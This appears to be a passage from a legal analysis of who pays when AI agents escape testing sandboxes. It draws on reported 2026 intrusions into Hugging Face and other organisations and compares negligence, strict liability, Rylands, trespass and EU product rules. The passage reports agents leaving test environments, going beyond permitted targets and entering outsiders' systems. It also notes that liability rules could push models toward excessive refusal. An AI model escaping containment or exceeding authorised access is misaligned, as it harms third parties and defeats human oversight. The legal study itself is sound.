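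Courts developed the exception for work such as excavation and demolition, and usually describe the risk as one of physical harm, so a judge would have to extend it to cover data theft. A victim would do better to lead with Anthropic's own omissions, which fit existing law.

The victim could also sue the contractor, Irregular, which owes its own duty of care. In California, each negligent defendant is liable for all of a claimant's economic damages, so the victim could collect them from whichever company could pay. The two companies would then argue about their shares, perhaps under their contract. According to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta attributed its own incident to a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing. That could help Meta recover money from Irregular, but neither company could use it as a defence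 against the victim, because a wrong setting that nobody checked is a common form of carelessness.

### AB 316 and evidence of later repairs

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would probably cover a testing contractor as well as a developer. OpenAI has described the Hugging Face attack as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed". Where AB 316 applies, the lack of human direction would not be a defence, even if OpenAI's description is accurate.

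The statute does less than some press coverage suggests. It creates no new claim, and the claimant still has to prove negligence. Defendants may still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could not argue that it is not liable because the agents acted by themselves, but it could argue that a careful company would not have expected them to do so. Jurors may find those arguments hard to tell apart.

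AB 316 may also make little difference to how developers defend themselves. Ramakrishnan searched and found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about a misaligned model by claiming that its behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. That defence is more sensible, because a company that admits it could not predict or control a dangerous model invites the question of why it ran the model at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning to AI.

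Under both California and federal law, a claimant cannot use repairs made after an event to prove that the defendant was negligent. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would be used as evidence of fault. For example, a claimant could not use OpenAI's removal of its package service after the July intrusion to show that keeping it had been negligent. A federal court could admit the change for another purpose, such as proving that an alternative was feasible if OpenAI disputed that.

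This protection covers only measures taken after the event that injured the claimant. OpenAI's first rebuild, from 5 to 7 July, came before agents entered Hugging Face, so a jury could hear about that rebuild and its shortcomings. In a claim over a later escape, the repairs made after July could also be evidence of what OpenAI knew.

The rule generally excludes evidence of the repair, but many courts admit a company's analysis of what went wrong. A jury is therefore likely to see OpenAI's blog post, which concedes that early signals should have triggered an earlier response. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised against publishing that concession, though it was useful to other developers.

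### Two proposals to extend negligence

Ramakrishnan wants judges to close the gap on financial loss by widening the developer's duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. For intrusions, a court could judge the agent's conduct by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute, and the developer's conduct by ordinary reasonable care. The plaintiff would then not have to prove that the developer intended the intrusion.

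This duty would be narrower than a general duty to prevent financial loss, which Ramakrishnan rejects as too broad. Someone who teaches a teenager to code should not routinely face a trial if the teenager later commits fraud online. A developer has a closer connection to the harm because it made the agent and its tendencies. Several developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. Ramakrishnan cites as precedent a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee, although the loss was purely financial.

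A Californian judge might still hesitate after the gas leak decision. But unlimited liability is less of a concern here, because the leak affected every business in the area, while an agent enters particular computers whose owners can be identified from logs. The word "release" is a harder problem, because the models in the 2026 tests escaped before release or outside ordinary use. Ramakrishnan argues elsewhere in the article that negligence should cover internal use, including escapes from testing, and a court that accepted the new duty would have little reason to limit it to release.

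The other proposal concerns proof. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime for a person, Ramakrishnan would let the claimant's case reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the claimant but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had taken care. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that usually results from negligence, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window.

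The main reason for this change is that outsiders lack the developer's knowledge. Claimants may also struggle to find expert witnesses, because many of the groups that test models were founded by former employees of the leading developers and depend on those developers for access. The rule would help a small organisation that knew only that a developer's agent had been in its system. Hugging Face would gain little from it, because OpenAI has already published a detailed account of its own failures.

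Critics could object that a model's bad behaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel, because even a careful developer cannot yet train a model that never misbehaves. In a hacking test, the attack alone proves little, because the developer has asked the model to attack something. A sensible version of the rule would require the claimant to show first that the agent malfunctioned by going outside its permitted targets.

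Other scholars would make foreseeability easier to prove. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that courts should assess it at a general level, so that a developer can foresee that models will sometimes act against their instructions even if it cannot foresee a particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty but argues that it does not show how to divide fault among the people involved. For example, Yao reports that before the Davos meeting, a user asked an agent for a speaking slot at a conference and it committed them to a $31,000 sponsorship. Both the user and the developer could have foreseen the general risk.

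Yao would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. A careful developer would design agents to check their limits, confirm important steps and keep records that a court could use. This approach is most helpful when an agent has a customer. In a test escape, the developer is also the user, and a court would mainly divide fault among the developer, any contractor and the victim.

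Lior's approach and Ramakrishnan's proposals solve different problems. Lior's more general treatment of foreseeability would help a claimant whose injury was unusual, but it would not allow recovery for purely financial loss or supply evidence of carelessness. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the widened duty would probably make the most difference, because foreseeability and breach are already the stronger parts of the claim.

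### How liability can discourage disclosure

Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing harm. A company that studies its failures creates evidence that it caused them and knew about the risk. Evidence that it knew can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same incentive not to investigate, but their regulators can require tests and punish concealment. AI developers face much weaker rules on testing and concealment, while the public depends heavily on these developers to explain what their models can do.

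The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI published its account in August, and by mid-November California had sued it, drawing on the company's own disclosures in the complaint. Another developer might conclude that it should investigate less, or have lawyers run the investigation to keep more of it confidential. But OpenAI and Anthropic published damaging reports when they could already expect to be sued. They began disclosing publicly after Hugging Face had found its intruder, so their reports are weak evidence of what a company does when nobody outside has noticed anything.

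Staying silent about an incident can also cost a developer money. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation as well as endangering the public. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures raise this cost by allowing extra damages against a developer that harms someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. A similar penalty could apply to companies that failed to hire independent investigators, or that caused catastrophic harm which a precaution in use at a comparable developer could have prevented. This last penalty would write the lesson of *The T.J. Hooper* into statute.

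Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability would be enough, and argues for regulators or independent experts with legal power to check developers' work beforehand. Part of the reason is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent where the potential harm is greatest. A developer facing a ruinous judgment might even take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

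### Lawsuits filed by December 2026

States and non-profit groups brought the main lawsuits over the 2026 intrusions, mostly under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which allow a court to order changes without deciding what any one victim lost. None of these lawsuits is a negligence claim by a company whose systems an agent entered.

The first was the anti-hacking suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which also relies on California's unfair competition law. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew agents were out of control before the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* adds that LASST accuses the company of switching off safeguards without supervising the agents closely. Those allegations would suit a negligence claim, but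 LASST's own loss would not, because ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST diverted its resources to educating regulators and the public. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can support an unfair competition claim, as long as the group did not spend it preparing the lawsuit.

On 12 November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and they also rely on the diversion of their own resources. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite AB 316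 and want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best.

A ban on more capable models is a much larger request than an order to repair test environments, and it fits the evidence less well. The summer's intrusions came from existing models, which developers could still test in the same sandboxes under the ban. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means and supervise five companies' research. The intrusions would better support an order requiring verified isolation before each test.

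California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given a flawed test environment and poor oversight. The complaint also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both points would help a private claimant if the state can prove them.

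California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. International Business Times UK says the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the case appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found. In a negligence case, that reply would be a limited defence, as is any appeal to industry custom.

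The nuisance claim involves a balance similar to Hand's. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements, but the ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalties.

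Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman includes a negligence count alongside strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It was filed on 1 June, before the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions, and concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". In September the state cited the hacking incidents when it asked for a temporary order against developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this request is a motion in the June case and was still pending in mid-November, although National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent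 Hacks* (2026) describes it as a second lawsuit.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

Hugging Face has the clearest loss, but in July it chose not to sue, as Jacobs (2026) reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. California generally allows at least two years for a negligence claim, so the company could still sue as late as July 2028.

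## Liability without proof of carelessness, and the English approach

On 7 July 2026, four days before AI agents entered Hugging Face's machines, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published a legal statement on who should pay when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. It concluded that England and Wales do not need a special liability law for AI. A victim with no contract would usually have to sue in negligence, as in the United States, and prove carelessness. Strict liability would remove that burden. Several existing rules impose it in some form, but none clearly applies when an agent enters a company's systems during a test.

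### Why the UKJT thinks existing law is enough

Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the UKJT, which the Ministry of Justice backs. Its statement does not bind any court but could still be influential, because English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

The UKJT starts from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so a court must decide which of the people and companies behind it should pay. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's view that the common law, which judges develop case by case, has often accommodated disruptive technology. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies that deal with each other, and negligence law will cover most of the rest. The UKJT considers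 it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

English courts have hardly tested this. According to the statement, as quoted in Law Gazette, nobody appears to have applied negligence law to AI failures so far. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further. The UKJT is also cautious about general-purpose models, because a developer cannot foresee every use customers will find for them. That reasoning should not help a developer much if a model escapes from the developer's own hacking test, because the developer chose that use.

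The developer could not rely on the agent's independence as a defence either. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child. An adult whose carelessness gives a child the chance to do damage usually remains liable, even if the child does the damage deliberately. California needed a statute, AB 316, to establish a similar rule for AI.

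### Vicarious liability and duties that a company cannot delegate

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UKJT rules out this form of strict liability for what AI agents do, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who has committed a wrong. OpenAI could be vicariously liable for an on-call engineer who carelessly let a test continue, but not for the agents in the test, so the claimant still needs to identify a careless human.

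A non-delegable duty is one that a company keeps even when it hires somebody else to do the work. Employers owe their staff such a duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients. In the UKJT's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool that turns out to be faulty. A&O Shearman explains that the trust could be liable to an injured patient even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. A hospital's scheduling agent could raise the same issue if it cancelled an urgent appointment and the patient came to harm.

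The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had no such relationship with Anthropic or its contractor, Irregular. English law has an exception for exceptionally dangerous work, similar to California's peculiar risk doctrine. But in 2008 the Court of Appeal said judges should keep this exception as narrow as possible and apply it only to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A hacking test on a network with no outside connection does not obviously meet that description.

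### Proving the cause

The UKJT also considered how a claimant could prove that a particular failure caused its loss. Normally the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes an alternative when several parties' breaches contributed to one harm, but none was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant can then succeed by showing that a defendant's breach materially contributed to the damage. Courts already use this approach for some industrial diseases and medical injuries, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle to exclude AI.

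A victim of the Anthropic intrusions would not need this approach for the open internet connection, because none of the intrusions could have happened without that connection. The approach would be more useful for omissions such as the lack of live monitoring, because monitoring alone might not have changed the outcome. Mandagere understands the principle to require more than one wrongdoer. If that is right, it would do little for a claimant suing OpenAI over several omissions that were all OpenAI's.

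A more generous rule comes from *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and it was scientifically impossible to establish whose asbestos had caused the workers' cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended this rule beyond personal injury, so a company that has lost data may be unable to rely on it.

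Claimants may get more practical help from the UKJT's suggestions about evidence. If a developer carelessly failed to keep logs, a court can view the claimant's evidence more favourably. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have happened. Anthropic's replays are close to this, and they are good evidence that the lack of a working, penalty-free way to abandon the task contributed to the research model's intrusion.

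Claimants must still prove fault. The UKJT, as quoted by Freshfields, says that where nobody was at fault and no special rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears the loss.

### *Rylands v. Fletcher* and the escaped agent

English law's best-known rule of strict liability comes from a case about a leaking reservoir. Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build the reservoir, and they came across five blocked mineshafts. Nobody realised that the shafts led to Fletcher's coal mine, which flooded in 1860 and again in 1861. The House of Lords held Rylands liable in 1868 even though he had not been careless himself. Under the rule, someone who brings onto their land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in or be liable for the damage.

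*Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026), by the barrister David Hart, applies this rule to the Hugging Face intrusion. Hart notes that two dam failures, in 1853 and 1864, had killed more than 300 people, and suggests that the deaths affected the judges' mood. If so, courts are under less pressure to invent a strict rule after the intrusions of 2026, which killed nobody.

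Later judges narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water* (1993), a tannery had spilled solvent over many years, and it seeped into the groundwater and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The water company lost its claim because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. A claimant must now show, as in negligence, that the type of harm was foreseeable. In 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that the rule covers only exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and that it protects interests in land.

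Parts of the analogy with an escaped agent work well. Hart thinks an agent that can conspire with others is certainly likely to do mischief if it gets out. Intrusion is the obvious harm to expect from a hacking test, and few businesses run one on their premises. Anthropic's position also resembles that of Rylands, since both hired a specialist and neither knew about the open route.

It is less clear that anything escaped in the legal sense. In 2012 the Court of Appeal rejected a *Rylands* claim over a fire that spread from a tyre store, partly because the tyres themselves had not escaped. OpenAI's models also stayed on the company's computers, though they sent commands to other people's machines. A judge could treat the commands as the dangerous thing, but OpenAI had not collected and stored them as Rylands did his water.

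The rule's connection to land is the bigger problem. Hugging Face's losses concerned data, software and staff time, and a company that rents computing power from a cloud provider usually has no legal interest in the building that houses the servers. To help such a claimant, a court would have to drop the land requirement, which is the rule's main remaining feature.

Hart sees a case for broader strict liability, because outsiders may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI system, but thinks English courts are unlikely to create it while most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. Hart also suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident, much as Rylands did not know about the mine workings. That comparison fits the first escapes in May better than the attack in July, because by then OpenAI's staff had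 found agents using the same service to get out.

### Trespass to goods

Hart expects a different claim, trespass to goods, to fill some of the gaps. Trespass to goods is direct interference with something in another person's possession, such as a phone or a server. In *Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for infecting a critic's phones with Pegasus spyware, so entering a device through software can be a trespass. But Saudi Arabia acted deliberately, and Hart knows of no case about unintentional entry into a database.

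Trespass is stricter than negligence in one respect, because an honest mistake about ownership is no defence. Someone who takes a stranger's coat from a restaurant, believing it is their own, still commits a trespass. A victim of the Anthropic intrusions could argue that the company meant its models to attack computers and was mistaken only about whose they were. The weakness in this argument is that the models, not Anthropic's staff, chose the real machines.

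Trespass law treats a blameless accident differently from a mistake. In 1951 the Court of Appeal rejected a trespass claim against contractors whose excavator hit a buried electric cable they had no reason to know about. A developer is therefore probably not liable in trespass for an escape that reasonable care could not have prevented.

The main advantage of trespass to goods in England may be that the claimant need not prove damage. Most English writers think this is the law, whereas Intel lost its trespass claim in California because its computers were unharmed. An English organisation might therefore have a claim even if an agent only read its files, provided that it possesses the server. A company that rents space on somebody else's machine would find it harder to bring this claim. Individuals whose private information the agent copied could have their own claim for misuse of that information.

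### The American case for strict liability

American courts have a wider rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use.

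Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies as ultrahazardous. Developers themselves report that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will remain imperfect. Strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means at the edge of current research, and would stop AI companies from leaving the public to pay for their accidents. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it each liable for the whole loss.

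The law professor Gabriel Weil reaches a similar conclusion in *Your AI Breaks It?* by comparing AI development to blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues that training the most advanced models is clearly not in common use, because it takes enormous computing resources. The dispute would then be whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care.

The Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence of such a risk than Porcaro thinks. Porcaro calls it a perfect example, partly because OpenAI tested the models with few safeguards. But missing safeguards are evidence of ordinary carelessness, while this kind of strict liability is for danger that remains even with safeguards in place. Better isolation would have removed most of the danger. The argument is more persuasive for agents that must work on live websites, because their operators cannot isolate them from other people's systems.

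Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. A court might extend it, especially if an intrusion caused physical harm, but a state legislature could do so more easily.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would deprive the public of too many benefits, and would develop negligence law instead. Developers receive only part of the benefit of a general-purpose model, so making them pay for all of its harm would encourage them to withhold useful abilities. For example, if a developer had to pay whenever someone used a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, the developer would have good reason to make the model refuse far too often.

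Weil would deal with lost benefits by subsidising useful AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine question, because the developer could collect the subsidy and still avoid liability by having the model refuse. A subsidy for each useful answer would work better in theory but would be extremely hard to run.

This objection is weaker against a narrow rule for test escapes. Making developers pay when a test agent enters an outsider's system would give them no reason to restrict what their commercial models tell people about medicine. The rule might discourage some safety tests, which benefit the public, but isolating a test properly will often cost less than abandoning it.

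Ramakrishnan also points out that courts have generally applied the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. That would protect a developer from many claims over its customers' misuse, but a developer running its own test is the user. The requirement that an activity be uncommon may become a better defence as more companies build powerful models.

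In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence fails when no known precaution would have prevented the harm, because a court then cannot identify anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan replies, as with the Pennsylvania drug case, that carrying on a dangerous activity at all can be careless. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk. The same reasoning could apply to a hacking test that nobody knows how to contain.

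Another objection concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three levels of precaution. Multiplying the chance of disaster by the loss gives these results:

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Total expected damage |
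| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would stop at the basic precautions, where its combined cost is lowest. Comprehensive precautions would cost another $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion in expected damage, but other people would receive most of that saving.

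Negligence could improve on this because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. If a jury would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer's total cost with them would fall to $50 million, less than with the basic ones. But if the jury required the comprehensive precautions, as the Hand formula would suggest, the developer would still pay less by choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan's point is therefore sound only if a developer can expect some credit for extra care that falls short of the ideal. The point also matters little for the 2026 intrusions, because their known costs were far too small to bankrupt a leading developer.

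### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability is already strict in some respects, and the EU has extended it to AI. Directive 2024/2853 covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

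Proving a defect in an AI system could be difficult, so the Directive helps claimants obtain evidence and meet the burden of proof. Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if the defendant does not comply with that order, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

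The UK Human Rights Blog calls this regime "qualified strict liability", because deciding whether a product is defective involves some of the same questions as negligence. A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict this defence. It could matter when an agent behaves unexpectedly, but less so once similar incidents are public.

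Suppose a company sells an agent in the EU in 2027, and the agent malfunctions and deletes a family's photographs and a small firm's accounts. The family could claim the cost of recovering the photographs. The firm could not, because the Directive compensates only individuals. It also excludes data that people use for professional purposes. The Directive does not list copying data as compensable damage, so an individual would have to claim under another law if an agent had only read or copied their files.

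Hugging Face would therefore fall outside the Directive even if a similar intrusion happened after 9 December. The research model behind most of the attack raises a separate problem, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A product is put into service when it is first used commercially in the EU, if it was not already on the market. A test in California would not count, but a developer that used an unreleased model for its business in an EU data centre might have put it into service.

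The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would also have helped businesses seeking compensation. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but a court could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The disclosure duty would have covered only high-risk AI systems, so it might not have applied to a hacking test. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving business victims to rely mainly on national liability law.

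### Product law in the UK and the United States

The UK still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's older product rules. As Clyde & Co explain, the Act probably covers an AI system inside a smart fridge but not the same system as standalone software. It also covers property damage only when the property is private. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act's treatment of software. Even if the Commission recommended copying the EU's definition of a product, a business victim would gain nothing unless Parliament also widened the types of loss the Act covers.

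In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and allowed a claim to proceed. Two years earlier, a California judge had decided that social media platforms were not products.

Ramakrishnan argues that treating models as products would still leave out some of the most serious risks, because product liability law applies to products that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a developer that let a thief steal a stored model, or one whose internal agent escaped. Courts could extend the rules to internal use, but Ramakrishnan warns that a broad enough extension could make a hobbyist liable for a defect in a free model that someone else built, because product liability normally reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan is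 more open to strict liability for blatant malfunctions in models that a company has sold.

Two bills in Congress would move federal law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers who publish certain technical information from some claims over mistakes that professionals make when using AI. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends. They focus on AI that customers use, so neither seems likely to help much if a system escapes during testing and harms someone.
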